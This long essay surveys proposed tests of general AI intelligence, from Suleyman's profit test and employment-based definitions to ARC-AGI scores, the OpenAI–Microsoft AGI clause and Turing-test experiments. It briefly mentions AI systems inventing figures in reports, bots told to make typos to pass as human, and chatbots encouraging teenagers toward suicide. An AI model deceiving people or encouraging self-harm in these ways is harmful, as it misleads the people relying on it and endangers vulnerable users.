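Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of the AI company DeepMind, proposed a single task instead of a list of jobs. The system would receive $100,000 and have to turn it into $1 million. According to Fortune (2023), it would think of an original product, write a plan for selling it online, find manufacturers and list the product for sale. Suleyman argued in *My new Turing test would see if AI can make $1 million* that chatbots may already have passed the Turing test, and that we learn little from this about what AI can achieve or how it will affect society.

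Hackaday (2023) objected that most people would fail this test, and that a simple spreadsheet script for picking mutual funds could pass if the investor waited long enough. At a return of 7 per cent a year, $100,000 takes about 34 years to become $1 million, so a deadline of a few months would rule out the script. Enforcing the test's requirements about the product and the manufacturers would also rule it out. The objection about people is harder to answer, because if most adults would fail, failing can't show that a machine lacks general intelligence.

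A system could also pass by luck. A fair bet that pays ten times the stake wins one time in ten, so if a hundred systems each put all $100,000 on such a bet, about ten would reach the million. Launching a product is partly a bet too, so a tester would need many runs, with different products and markets, to judge the system by its profits.

Information Age's *A new Turing test should see if AI can make money* quotes Suleyman as wanting to know whether a machine can make a meaningful difference in the world, not whether it is "intelligent as such". His test is reasonable for that purpose, and he did not claim that it measures general intelligence. Experimenters have since tried smaller versions in which a model runs a shop.

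### What paid work has in its favour

One argument for measuring general capability by paid work is that jobs were not chosen to test machines. Roofers, for example, have helpers because roofs leak and one person can't carry everything up a ladder. Someone who writes a test for machines tends to choose questions with short answers that are easy to mark, and these may also be easy for machines. A list of jobs includes plenty of work that is tedious to describe and hard to mark, and that people were doing before anyone thought of giving it to a computer.

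The list is also long, which changes the inference a tester has to make. A tester using Dennett's quick probe infers thousands of unchecked abilities from a few well-chosen questions. A tester who had watched one system do 600 jobs out of 1,000 would have checked most of the list. In practice nobody can test that many jobs, so every work benchmark uses a sample. The people who choose the sample reintroduce some of the bias that taking the list from the economy was supposed to remove. GDPval, for example, covers only work done mostly on a computer.

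Another advantage is that the person who pays for the work bears the consequences if it is bad. A farmer who pays for a survey of his land and builds a fence in the wrong place will get complaints from his neighbour, whereas an interrogator who picks the wrong witness loses nothing. Payment doesn't prove quality, however. *The Turing Trap* (Brynjolfsson, 2022) includes burning incense and chanting over the sick in a list of ancient Greek work, and presumably the customers were often satisfied. Customer satisfaction is good evidence about fences but much weaker evidence about medicine or investment advice, where a client may not find out for years that the work was bad.

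Paid work also gives a machine no reason to pretend to be a person. A wrong sum can help it seem human in Turing's game, but in a payroll office the same mistake can leave an employee without her wages. A machine can still deceive people about the quality of its work, such as by inventing the figures in a tidy report, and a grader in a hurry may not notice. But people in many jobs routinely check figures and know how to do it.

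The last reason is that paid work measures something people care about, whatever they think intelligence is. A government planning for pensions and unemployment would like to know what share of paid work machines can do. The score puts an upper limit on how much work machines could take over at the time of measurement, which no conversation with a chatbot can provide. It doesn't predict what employers will do next because, as the computer scientist José Hernández-Orallo points out, what AI is able to do can differ from what people allow it to do.

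### A thousand narrow programs

Nilsson wrote that real human-level AI would necessarily mean that machines could do most of the tasks people do for pay. Even if that is true, machines could do most of those tasks without having human-level intelligence. If a company built a separate program for each of a thousand jobs, the programs together could do most paid work, but none would have general intelligence because each could do only its own job.

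The Charter uses the plural "systems", so read literally, it might count the thousand programs as AGI. The objection does not apply to Nilsson's test if the tester keeps its condition about learning. When a new job appears, such as inspecting a kind of battery that didn't exist last year, a general system learns it from the manual and a few days with an experienced inspector, while the owner of the thousand programs has to commission another one. A tester should therefore record how much help a system needed to learn each job, as well as how many jobs it can do. Adams and colleagues' first requirement is that a new task should not require anyone to reprogram the system.

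The objection applies less to today's large language models than it did to Watson, since one model can both draft a contract and debug a program. But developers also train models on particular kinds of office work, and a score alone doesn't show how much that training contributed.

### Work without wages and work with hands

A measure based on pay leaves out much of what people do. A father who gets a feverish toddler to sleep uses patience, judgement and a good deal of knowledge about that child, and nobody pays him. Defenders of the measure can reply that these abilities still appear in the economy, because nurses and nannies do similar things for wages. This reply works for most household tasks but less well for friendship, because paid companionship is something different. Whether friendship belongs to general intelligence is a separate question, though the fact that clever people can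 lose all their friends may suggest that keeping them takes some kind of intelligence.

Physical work raises a different difficulty, because testers leave it out even though it is paid. Fortune (2025) paraphrases OpenAI's definition as covering most economically valuable "cognitive" tasks, but the Charter's definition does not contain the word "cognitive". Adding it removes the cleaner and the roofer's helper from Nilsson's list. There is a case for excluding physical work when measuring intelligence, since a paralysed accountant is as intelligent as any other, but the case is poor when predicting the effect on society, because a great many people work with their hands.

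Excluding physical work may remove some of the hardest problems, even from a test of intelligence. Brynjolfsson quotes the robotics researcher Hans Moravec, who observed in 1988 that it was comparatively easy to make computers perform at an adult level on intelligence tests or at draughts, and difficult or impossible to give them the perception and mobility of a one-year-old. Getting a wardrobe down a narrow staircase takes planning and a sense of how the wardrobe will move when it tips, as well as strength. A test confined to desk work can't measure whether a machine has that sense.

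### One system with three scores

There are several ways to count "most economically valuable work." For example, a hypothetical building firm might have five kinds of work, and an AI system might be able to do all the desk work but none of the building.

| Work | Hours a week | Pay per hour | Weekly pay | Can the system do it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drawing plans | 20 | $120 | $2,400 | Yes |
| Structural calculations | 10 | $120 | $1,200 | Yes |
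| Quotes for customers | 10 | $50 | $500 | Yes |
| Invoices and payroll | 10 | $40 | $400 | Yes |
| Building the houses | 150 | $20 | $3,000 | No |
| Total | 200 | | $7,500 | |

The share of the firm's work that the system can do depends on how the tasks are weighted. It is 80 per cent if every task counts equally, since the system does four of the five. It is 25 per cent if tasks are weighted by hours (50 of 200) and 60 per cent if they are weighted by wages ($4,500 of $7,500).

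The equal count is the easiest to manipulate, even by accident. If the person who draws up the list splits "building the houses" into foundations, brickwork, carpentry, roofing, plastering and painting, the list grows to ten tasks and the system's score falls from 80 to 40 per cent, although the system hasn't changed. Counting by hours or wages avoids this, because splitting a task doesn't add to its total hours or wages.

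Wages are also a flawed measure, because they depend on scarcity as well as difficulty. If a housing boom makes builders scarce and their pay doubles to $40 an hour, the system's score by wages falls from 60 to 43 per cent, even though bricks are no harder to lay. The system's own success can also lower its score. Once anyone can get plans and payroll done for almost nothing, the pay for that work will drop. If it drops to a tenth while builders still earn $20 an hour, the firm's desk work is worth $450 a week, and a system that can do all of it scores 13 per cent. An AI system could therefore keep failing to do most economically valuable work because the work it learns to do loses its economic value.

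The standard remedy is to hold prices fixed, as economists do when they compare a country's output in different years. The tester uses prices from an early date, before the machines arrived. This stops the score from shifting as pay changes, but someone still has to choose the date and defend the choice.

Counting each job category equally, if the categories are sensibly drawn, comes closer to measuring breadth than weighting by hours or wages, though none of the three counts is quite right for a claim about general intelligence. Hours and wages give a very common job a large weight, even though doing it for a million employers takes no more intelligence than doing it for one. Hours are better for estimating how many people a machine might replace, and wages for estimating how much money employers might save. Publishing all three counts lets readers pick the one that fits their question.

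### Jobs that don't exist yet

The list of jobs changes over time, as do the prices. Brynjolfsson reports that 60 per cent of people now work in occupations that did not exist in 1940, so a machine that could do every job from that year could do the jobs of only about 40 per cent of workers today. He also imagines that Daedalus, the craftsman of Greek legend, built machines 3,500 years ago that did all the work of his fellow Greeks, from herding sheep to repairing carts. Those machines would have scored 100 per cent on an employment test of the time, even though they had no information about vaccines or electricity.

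Updating the list of paid work creates another problem. Hernández-Orallo observes that when AI takes over a task, people tend to move to new ones, such as setting goals for AI systems, monitoring them and preparing their training material. A list of what people currently do for pay will then fill up with work that machines can't yet do or aren't allowed to do, and a machine might never do "most" of it, however capable it became.

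A fixed list avoids that problem but goes out of date. Nilsson's condition about learning helps here too, because the age of the list would matter much less if a system could learn new occupations as readily as a person does. A bright Greek shepherd brought to the present as a child could have become a nurse and learned to give vaccines, which the machines of Daedalus could not have done.

### The Turing trap

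Brynjolfsson's main argument is that workers can lose bargaining power when developers aim at measures like these. He distinguishes automation, in which a machine does what a worker used to do, from augmentation, in which it lets a worker do more. A worker has bargaining power as long as her employer needs what she knows. If a machine can do the same tasks, the employer can own that knowledge and copy it, and she has little left to bargain with. Wealth then passes to the owners of the machines, and political power tends to follow it. Those who have lost out can no longer do much to change their position, which Brynjolfsson calls the Turing trap.

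Augmentation has usually gone better for workers. An employer will pay more for someone who can drive a bulldozer than for someone with a shovel. Jet engines let each pilot carry far more passengers, and demand for flights grew so much that airlines employed more pilots. Median hourly wages have risen more than tenfold since 1820. Brynjolfsson admits that AI may not follow this pattern.

He thinks developers and employers nevertheless favour automation too much. A researcher who tries to copy a human ability knows it is possible, because people do it. A manager can replace one worker with a machine on one task and compare the results within a week, while finding a new way for people and machines to work together means reorganising the business.

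The Turing test encourages this directly, because it gives a machine credit only for resembling a person. A machine that can do something no person can must hide that ability to pass. The employment test allows a machine to work in any way, but it still gives credit for jobs the machine can do in a person's place. A system that let every nurse look after twice as many patients, but couldn't run a ward alone, might be one of the most useful inventions of the century. It would count for almost nothing under the Charter's definition, which requires high autonomy. Brynjolfsson quotes Nilsson's sentence about automating most paid tasks as an example of the goal that has attracted many of the field's best minds.

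One strength of Suleyman's test is that the system has to sell an original product. Brynjolfsson holds that most of the value the economy has created since ancient times came from new goods and services. But the test rewards profit from any source, including a product that only lets other firms dismiss their staff.

The employment test can still correctly measure how many jobs a machine can do, even if people would be wise not to try to raise that number. People don't have to let a machine do a task alone just because it can, since a system that can write a whole care plan can also check a nurse's draft. But the argument is a good reason to run a second test that compares what people achieve with the system and without it.

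### The AGI clause

For about seven years the definition of AGI also had legal consequences. In July 2019 OpenAI announced that it would license some of its "pre-AGI technologies", with Microsoft as its preferred partner. The companies' contract became public in 2026 as an exhibit in the trial between Elon Musk and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. According to *Microsoft and OpenAI’s definition of AGI was just revealed* (2026), it used the Charter's definition but made it singular, "a highly autonomous system", so a lawyer could have argued that a collection of narrow programs would not count.

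OpenAI's licences to Microsoft did not cover AGI, and OpenAI's board was to decide when the company had reached it, according to a passage from OpenAI's website in CryptoSlate's *AGI is excluded from IP licenses with Microsoft*. OpenAI could therefore cut Microsoft off by announcing that it had reached AGI. Fortune reports that Microsoft worried about a premature announcement.

A later agreement reportedly added a profit test. The programmer Simon Willison (2026), in *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*, quotes a December 2024 report that, under a 2023 agreement, OpenAI would reach AGI only when its systems could generate the maximum profits to which its earliest investors were entitled, about $100 billion. According to The Decoder's *The true definition of AGI is maximum returns*, this supplemented the condition about outperforming people at work rather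 than replacing it. Profit is easier to verify than general intelligence, but it is a poor substitute for it. A company could earn $100 billion from one very good program for placing advertisements, and a system that could do every job might earn its makers little if competitors sold the same thing.

In October 2025 the companies changed their terms so that an independent panel of experts would have to verify any declaration of AGI (OpenAI, 2025). Microsoft's rights to models and products would now run to 2032 and include models built after AGI. Once the panel verified AGI, Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's technology would no longer be exclusive, and OpenAI would stop paying Microsoft a share of revenue. If that happened before 2030, Microsoft would also lose its rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods. Transformer's *What you need to know about the OpenAI restructure* noted that nobody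 outside knew what definition the panel would use. Under the Charter's wording, the panel would have had to decide whether "most" referred to tasks, hours or wages, and that decision would have settled the verdict for a system like the one at the building firm.

In February 2026 OpenAI and Microsoft said that their definition of AGI and the process for determining whether it had been reached were unchanged. But under the agreement that OpenAI (2026) announced on 27 April, its payments to Microsoft continue through 2030, up to a total cap, "independent of OpenAI's technology progress". Microsoft keeps its licence through 2032, though it is no longer exclusive. Willison and the news site The Verge both concluded that the AGI clause was dead. These terms appear to be still in force in December 2026, so a declaration of AGI would no longer change what either company owes the other.

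Amazon's investment in OpenAI may have had a similar condition. The Standard's *Amazon's US$50 billion OpenAI investment may depend on IPO or AGI* reported in early 2026 that, according to unnamed sources, $35 billion of the planned investment would depend on OpenAI either reaching an AGI milestone or moving to sell shares to the public. The filings that GeekWire examined include an event that would oblige Amazon to buy its remaining shares within five business days, but the public version does not disclose what the event is. Amazon had completed the full $50 billion by the end of July, according to a Financial Times report cited in Insider Monkey's *Amazon (AMZN) Paid $50 Billion for OpenAI*. Because Amazon could also buy the shares whenever it chose, the payment is not evidence that anyone had decided OpenAI had reached AGI.

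## The case that neither test measures generality

Some researchers think both tests are flawed because they measure what a system can do but not how it gained that ability. A company that knows roughly what a test contains, whether small talk or nursing care plans, can buy enough examples and train a model on them until the score rises. Marcus and his co-authors made a short version of this argument in their letter. The AI researcher François Chollet made the fullest version in his 2019 paper *On the Measure of Intelligence*. He argued that a developer with unlimited training data can reach any level of skill at a given task, so skill alone can't show how intelligent the system is.

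### Equal skill, unequal practice

Chollet defines intelligence as efficiency in acquiring new skills. Suppose two programs learn a card game, and each now beats the club champion in 60 games out of 100. The first played 50 million practice games and the second played 200. A test of skill gives them the same score, but by Chollet's definition the second is much more intelligent because it needed far less practice. If the club then made the jacks wild, the second program might adjust in an evening, while the first might need several million more games.

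We also have to allow for built-in knowledge, which Chollet calls "priors". If the second program's maker wrote a good strategy into it at the start, needing only 200 games of practice is less impressive. Chollet also considers how much the test differs from the practice, because a program may simply remember hands it has seen before. In his formula, a system's score on a task rises with that difference and falls as its priors and experience grow. He averages the scores over a range of tasks.

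According to The Decoder, Chollet holds that being general means being able to solve any new task unaided, rather than having been trained on many tasks. On this view, a model trained on all 44 occupations in GDPval might have 44 skills and very little general intelligence.

One objection is that people train too. The professionals GDPval compares models with had years of practice, and nobody takes that as evidence that they lack general ability. Chollet's defenders can answer that the amounts are very different. A thirteen-year-old has heard perhaps 100 million words, while developers train large language models on more than ten trillion, about 100,000 times as many. But the child also inherited a brain shaped by hundreds of millions of years of evolution, and nobody knows how many words of training that is equivalent to. Chollet's comparison therefore works much better between two programs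 with recorded training data than between a program and a person.

How much efficiency matters also depends on how often the work changes. A hospital that wants help with routine care plans can ignore how many examples the model needed, but that number matters when a new disease appears and there are only forty known cases to learn from.

### Puzzles that nobody has practised

Chollet published a set of puzzles, now called ARC-AGI-1, with his paper to apply the definition. *ARC Prize 2025* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2026) describes the format. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, typically three. A hidden rule, such as deleting every shape except the largest, turns the first grid of each pair into the second. The solver has two attempts to apply the rule to a new grid. Each puzzle has its own rule, and the solver needs no language or facts, only the sort of knowledge children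 have by about age four, such as that objects hold together. Two people who tried the private puzzles scored 97 and 98 per cent.

The puzzles were much harder for machines. The ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) reports that the winning program in a 2020 contest solved about 20 per cent of them, by brute-force search through combinations of hand-written operations. The foundation, which Chollet co-founded, released a harder set called ARC-AGI-2 in 2025. People spend about five minutes on each of its puzzles, compared with 30 seconds for the originals.

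ARC-AGI-3, which followed in March 2026, consists of small video games without instructions. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells and can press a few keys or click on cells. The player has to explore to find out what the keys do, guess what counts as winning and plan how to achieve it. The designers avoided letters, numbers and conventions such as green for "go".

The score depends on how many actions the system takes. The baseline for each level is the number of actions taken by a middle-ranked person among those who completed it, such as the third best of five. The testers divide the baseline by the system's number of actions and square the result. If the baseline is 10 actions, a system that takes 20 gets 25 per cent for that level, and one that takes 50, the most the testers allow, gets 4 per cent. Later levels count for more. In a five-level game, a system that matches the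 baseline on the first three levels and then gets stuck scores 40 per cent, because those levels carry 6 of the 15 points.

When ARC-AGI-3 launched, the best model scored 0.5 per cent. Scores then rose quickly, according to figures in *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public* (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2026), *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize) and *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026).

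| Model | Reported (2026) | Standard scaffold | Developer's scaffold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | March | 0.5% | – |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | July | 7.8% | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | September | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | December | 70.3% | 100% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | December | 81.2% | – |
| Gemini 4 Argon | December | 49.8% | 97.5% |

The winner of the 2025 ARC-AGI-2 contest solved 24 per cent of the private puzzles. Faisal reports that Yi-Chia Chen won in December 2026 with 91.25 per cent, and that four teams passed the 85 per cent needed for the grand prize.

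### What the new scores measure

The two columns of scores differ because they come from different scaffolds. A scaffold, which ARC Prize calls a harness, is the software around a model that lets it work through many steps. With the standard scaffold, the model carries forward only the notes it saves. The developer's scaffold also preserves the model's private reasoning between moves and condenses the record when it gets long.

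Constantin (2026), in *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model*, points out that the most widely shared comparison, Astra's 99.9 per cent against Sol's 7.8, used different scaffolds. That is correct, but the title overstates the scaffold's effect. OpenAI had already given Sol the same two advantages in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), raising its score from 13.3 to 38.3 per cent on the public games, which are easier than the private ones on which Astra scored 99.9. Most of Astra's improvement over Sol must therefore have come from the newer model.

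The standard scaffold is better for comparing companies, and the developer's better shows what a customer's copy can do. Chollet told The Decoder that he accepts different settings if testers report them and the cost clearly. Neither scaffold contains advice about the games, but Zeng and colleagues' scaffold makes the model write each game's rules as a program and test them against what has happened so far. With it, two Claude models reached 99 per cent on the public games, but part of the credit belongs to the people who worked out how a player should think. Such help may not carry over to other games. The *ARC-AGI-3* paper describes a scaffold that raised Claude Opus 4.6's score from 0 to 97.1 per cent on one game but left it at 0 on another. The foundation inferred that models were not held back by how well they saw the grid, although *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (2026)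 argues that perception affects the scores more than planning does.

ARC Prize says that people can solve 100 per cent of the games, which means that at least two of the ten people who tried each game finished it, not that any one person can finish them all. From the records of play, OpenAI estimated that the average tester would score 48 per cent on the public games. By that estimate, Sol with OpenAI's settings was about ten points behind the average tester, whereas a human score of 100 would have put it more than sixty behind. Astra has since passed the human baseline, and it used fewer actions than the median person on 96 per cent of levels.

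A more serious doubt is whether the puzzles are still new to the models. Testers gave Google's Gemini 3 an ARC puzzle as a grid of numbers, without naming the test or saying which number stood for which colour. The model's reasoning still referred to 3 as green and 6 as magenta, which are the colours the puzzles use. Chollet and colleagues concluded that its training had included a lot of ARC material, though they couldn't tell whether Google had intended this. A developer can go further by having a model generate millions of similar puzzles, check its own answers and train on the reasoning that worked. The private puzzles are then hardly new to the model, even though they remain secret.

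Narrow programs built for the ARC-AGI puzzles can also do fairly well on them. In 2025 Alexia Jolicoeur-Martineau built a network with only 7 million parameters (the numbers adjusted during training), while leading language models have many billions. It solved 45 per cent of ARC-AGI-1 and 8 per cent of ARC-AGI-2, but it couldn't answer a simple question from a customer.

The foundation tried to prevent this in ARC-AGI-3 by making the private games unlike the public ones. That helps, but the score still counts only the actions a model takes in the game. It leaves out any practice the model had on other games during training, which Chollet's definition says to include. It also leaves out money. Astra's best run cost about $340 for each of the 55 games, while ARC Prize estimates that the electricity a person's brain uses on a game costs less than a tenth of a cent. The two figures aren't directly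 comparable, since one is a price and the other covers only electricity, but people would have come out well ahead on a score based on money.

Even so, the rise in scores from under 1 per cent to nearly 100 per cent in six months is strong evidence that models got better at working out unfamiliar rules. ARC Prize found that Astra wrote out the games' mechanics as logical rules and invented its own shorthand for keeping track, as a good human player might. Anyone who said in March that a low score showed a lack of general intelligence should now give the high score some weight.

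ARC Prize had said from the start that a perfect score would not prove AGI, because the games are small and predictable and have fixed goals. Chollet prefers the criterion he gave in 2024, that AGI will have arrived when nobody can make tasks that are easy for ordinary people but hard for AI. No single test can establish that, so the designers make a new one after each success. They plan to release ARC-AGI-4 in early 2027, with tasks that require new ideas. If most people can't do those tasks either, an AI's failure will not show a gap between AI and ordinary people, and the test will no longer fit Chollet's criterion.

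Chollet and colleagues also argued in January 2026 that AI reasons well only where its training covers the subject and its answers can be checked. AI's mathematical results since then, including the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, don't settle whether this is true, because mathematics meets both conditions unusually well. A better test would be a task with little written about it and no set of correct answers, such as calming a dispute between two families over a well.

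### Every possible environment at once

The designers of ARC-AGI have to choose which games to include. Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter avoided that choice in 2007 by including every environment a computer could simulate. Their measure of an agent's intelligence is

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) V(π, μ)

Here π is the agent's rule for choosing its next action given everything it has seen. An environment, μ, is anything that responds to the agent's actions and sometimes gives it a reward. V(π, μ) is the total reward the agent can expect there, on a scale from 0 to 1. K(μ) is the environment's complexity, measured as the length in bits of the shortest program that simulates it. The weight 2^(−K(μ)) halves with each extra bit, so simple environments count most. Σ adds up the weighted rewards over all the environments, and Υ (upsilon) is the total.

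Suppose there were only two environments, a button game with a complexity of 3 bits and a maze with a complexity of 5 bits. (Real programs would be longer.) Their weights would be 1/8 and 1/32.

| | Weight | Agent A's reward | Agent B's reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Button game | 0.125 | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| Maze | 0.03125 | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| Weighted total, Υ | | 0.116 | 0.091 |

Agent B has the higher plain average, 0.7 against 0.5, but A is more intelligent by this measure because the simpler game counts four times as much.

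Unlike the other tests, Legg and Hutter's measure captures how quickly an agent learns. The agent isn't told which environment it is in and loses reward while finding out, so slow learners do badly. But the score doesn't depend on how the agent acquired its rule. A program that had practised in many environments beforehand would get full credit for what it had learned, which Chollet would object to.

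Nobody can calculate Υ, because the sum has infinitely many terms and no program can work out K in general. To see why, suppose one could. You could then write a program that searches through environments until it finds one with a complexity of more than a billion bits, and simulates it. But your program would be only a few pages long, so the environment's complexity couldn't be more than a billion bits. Chollet's formula can't be calculated either, because it also uses the lengths of shortest programs to measure priors and experience, so he needed puzzles.

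In 2011 Legg and Joel Veness estimated the measure for some simple learning programs by trying them in randomly generated environments. They first had to choose a programming language, which affects the results because a program that is short in one language may be long in another. Jan Leike and Hutter showed in 2015 that, with a language picked for the purpose, almost any fixed rule of behaviour can score close to the maximum. Even in a sensible language, a program that simulates a law office might be millions of bits long, so the office would get practically no weight and an agent that failed there would lose almost nothing from its score. The formula replaces the choice of tasks with a choice of language, which is harder to argue about in plain terms.

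### A profile of abilities

If testers must choose a list of abilities, they can still publish the result for each one separately. *A Definition of AGI*, published by Dan Hendrycks and many co-authors in October 2025, does this. By its definition, an AI counts as AGI if its thinking skills are at least as broad and as strong as those of an adult with a good education. Its list of ten abilities, each worth 10 points, comes from the Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory, which psychologists developed from a century of tests on people.

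| Ability | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| Reasoning on the spot | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Storing long-term memories | 0 | 0 |
| Retrieving long-term memories | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 27 | 57 |

Both models are old by the standards of late 2026, but the zero for storing memories shows how a profile can reveal a specific weakness. GPT-5 could write a competent essay but wouldn't remember the next day that you had asked for it. Hendrycks and his co-authors note that developers partly hide this weakness by letting models read very long inputs, so the models can reread earlier material instead of remembering it. Neither a short chat nor a work benchmark that allows one attempt at each task would reveal the problem.

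The total is less useful than the profile because it depends on a decision to weight the ten abilities equally. If storing memories counted for 30 points and the other nine abilities split the remaining 70 equally, GPT-5's total would drop from 57 to 44. If a system were scored by its weakest ability, GPT-5 would get zero. Neither rule is obviously wrong. A task with several steps can fail because of one weak ability, but many people with poor hearing are as intelligent as anyone else.

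The list may also omit abilities that nearly everyone has, because psychologists built it from tests on which people differ. Almost any adult can tell when a colleague is about to cry, so a test of that ability would be useless for ranking adults, but it might separate machines from people very well.

*Levels of AGI* (2023), by Meredith Ringel Morris, Legg and others at Google DeepMind, proposed a coarser profile that separates performance (how well a system does) from generality (how wide a range it covers). An "emerging" system performs about as well as an unskilled person. The higher levels are graded against adults who have the relevant skill. A "competent" system does at least as well as the median, an "expert" one reaches the 90th percentile, a "virtuoso" one reaches the 99th, and a "superhuman" one beats everyone. On this scale, the Go program AlphaGo was a narrow virtuoso, ChatGPT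 in 2023 was an emerging general system, and nothing had yet reached competent AGI.

This scheme makes some arguments easier to settle, because two people who disagree about whether ChatGPT is AGI may find that one means wide coverage and the other means skill. But the paper gives no fixed list of tasks, and a general system has to reach its level on "most" of them. As with the building firm, the answer depends on how someone splits and counts the tasks. The paper does include learning new skills among the tasks, which would exclude a thousand narrow programs.

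### Whether there is one thing to measure

Other critics doubt that there is any general intelligence to measure. Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, said in late 2025 that human intelligence is highly specialised and seems general to us only because we can't think of the problems we are blind to. A 1997 theorem by David Wolpert and William Macready gives this some support. Averaged over all possible problems of a certain kind, no search method does better than any other, so a method that is good at some must be bad at others. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, replied that LeCun was confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence. Hassabis has the stronger argument, because nobody needs to be good at every mathematically possible problem to count as general, and most of those problems are noise that no one will ever face. But LeCun's point does mean that "general"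 always has to be defined over some range of problems, and people have so far set that range by what humans can do.

Researchers met at the Royal Society in London on 2 October 2025 to mark the 75th anniversary of Turing's paper. According to The New World's *Was the Turing Test always meaningless?*, the philosopher Shannon Vallor called the concept of AGI meaningless, and nearly all the speakers said much the same of the Turing test. The computer scientist Wendy Hall, who led the event, thought Turing had overestimated people's intelligence, because they are so easy to fool. *Why It's Time to Sunset the Turing Test*, in Communications of the ACM, reports the English scholar Sarah Dillon as saying that a pass proves only that a machine can imitate some human intellectual operations.

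Much of the discussion was about harm. Speakers mentioned lawyers who filed briefs containing material a model had made up, and teenagers whom chatbots had encouraged to kill themselves. The computer scientist Alan Kay and the musician Peter Gabriel wanted a worldwide safety regime for AI, like the one for airlines that about 190 countries accept. *Celebrating the 75th Anniversary of the Turing Test* (Hawes, 2026) draws on the meeting to explore how people might talk differently about machine intelligence and ask more of it.

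These concerns are a reason to test directly for safety and usefulness. A tester doesn't need a view about what intelligence is to count how many of the cases cited in a legal brief are real, or to check what a chatbot tells a user who sounds desperate. A law firm or a parent would learn more from these results than from a Turing test or a puzzle score.

Safety testers would still have to find out how general an AI system is. Airline inspectors know what an aeroplane is for and can list most of the ways it might fail. The more kinds of new task an AI system can take on, the less complete any such list will be.

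## Can people tell a machine from a person in a short conversation?

Wendy Hall said at the Royal Society that people are easy to fool, and she had sixty years of examples to draw on. One of the first was Joseph Weizenbaum's Eliza, the pattern-matching program in Rapaport's Hamlet example. It looked for a keyword and reworded the user's sentence as a reply, so that "I am worried about my exam" might come back as "How long have you been worried about your exam?" If it found no keyword, it replied with something like "Please go on". Weizenbaum's best-known script cast the program as a psychotherapist, who can answer almost anything with a question and doesn't have to know any facts. Users still credited it with human qualities, a habit researchers call the Eliza effect.

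The psychiatrist Kenneth Colby designed his program PARRY to play a patient with paranoia. PARRY tracked its levels of fear, anger and mistrust, which rose when the interviewer touched on a sore subject. In *Can Expert Judges, Using Transcripts of Teletyped Psychiatric Interviews*, Colby (1972) asked whether psychiatrists could tell interviews with the program from interviews with real patients. They were right about half the time, no better than guessing. Colby's group also sent transcripts to computer scientists, and 32 of the 67 who replied were right. But these judges only read the interviews, so they couldn't follow up on an odd answer. Odd answers were also weak evidence of a machine, since a real patient with paranoia might give them too.

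The Loebner Prize, set up in 1990, let judges ask their own questions. *Human or Not?* (Jannai, Meron and colleagues, 2023) puts the reward for fooling all four judges at $100,000. The contest ran until 2020 without declaring that any program had passed.

The University of Reading's *Turing Test success marks milestone in computing history* (2014) announced that Eugene Goostman, a program posing as a 13-year-old boy from Ukraine, was the first to pass the Turing test. It convinced 10 of 30 judges that it was human in five-minute chats, according to Imperial College London's *DoC Professor disputes whether computer 'Eugene Goostman' passed Turing Test*. Physics Today's *Competition claims a computer has passed the Turing test* (2014) gives the pass mark as more than 30 per cent, so it needed at least 10. Critics replied that the boy's age and second language excused both his grammar and the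 gaps in his knowledge.

### Two minutes with a stranger

Large language models had less need of personas that would excuse their mistakes, but experimenters still gave them some. In 2023 the company AI21 Labs released an online game in which players chatted for two minutes with a stranger and then guessed whether it was a person or a bot. More than 1.5 million people played in the first month. Players usually sent four or five messages per chat, each of at most 100 characters. The company gave its bots names, jobs and personalities. One bot was Maria, a sassy 42-year-old production worker from Rio de Janeiro who never used capitals, was bad at maths and wouldn't answer factual questions. Some bots left the chat if the other player was offensive.

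Jannai and colleagues report that players guessed correctly in 68 per cent of games. They were right 73 per cent of the time when their chat partner was a person, but only 60 per cent when it was a bot. These figures imply that about 38 per cent of the games were against bots, since 0.38 × 60 + 0.62 × 73 comes to 68. A player who always answered "human" would therefore have been right in about 62 per cent of games, only about six points below the players' actual score.

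Players caused some of the difficulty themselves. Many pretended to be bots, which must have lowered the 73 per cent. The company had told some of its bots to make typos. In 26,000 chats with bots where somebody remarked on spelling, players identified the bot only 54.7 per cent of the time, probably because they took a typo as proof of a human being.

In a public game, researchers can't control who plays or how seriously they play. For *People cannot distinguish GPT-4 from a human in a Turing test*, Jones and Bergen (2024) recruited 500 people online and assigned them to roles at random. Each interrogator had one five-minute conversation with one witness. Interrogators called GPT-4 human in 54 per cent of games, GPT-3.5 in 50 per cent, Eliza in 22 per cent and real people in 67 per cent.

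The paper's title relies on interrogators judging GPT-4 human in 54 per cent of games, which was statistically no different from a coin toss. But in a two-party format, 50 per cent is the right standard only if interrogators also call real people human half the time. They did so 67 per cent of the time, and the gap between that and GPT-4's rate was larger than chance would readily explain. At these rates, in 100 games with GPT-4 and 100 with people, interrogators would correctly identify GPT-4 in 46 games and a person in 67, for a total of 113 right answers out of 200, or about 57 per cent. So people could distinguish GPT-4 from a human, though only slightly better than by guessing.

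### The three-party games

A three-party test avoids this problem because every verdict is a choice between one person and one machine. Jones and Bergen (2026) ran the largest test of this kind in *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test*. They released a preprint in March 2025, and the journal PNAS published the study in May 2026 with a longer version of the experiment added.

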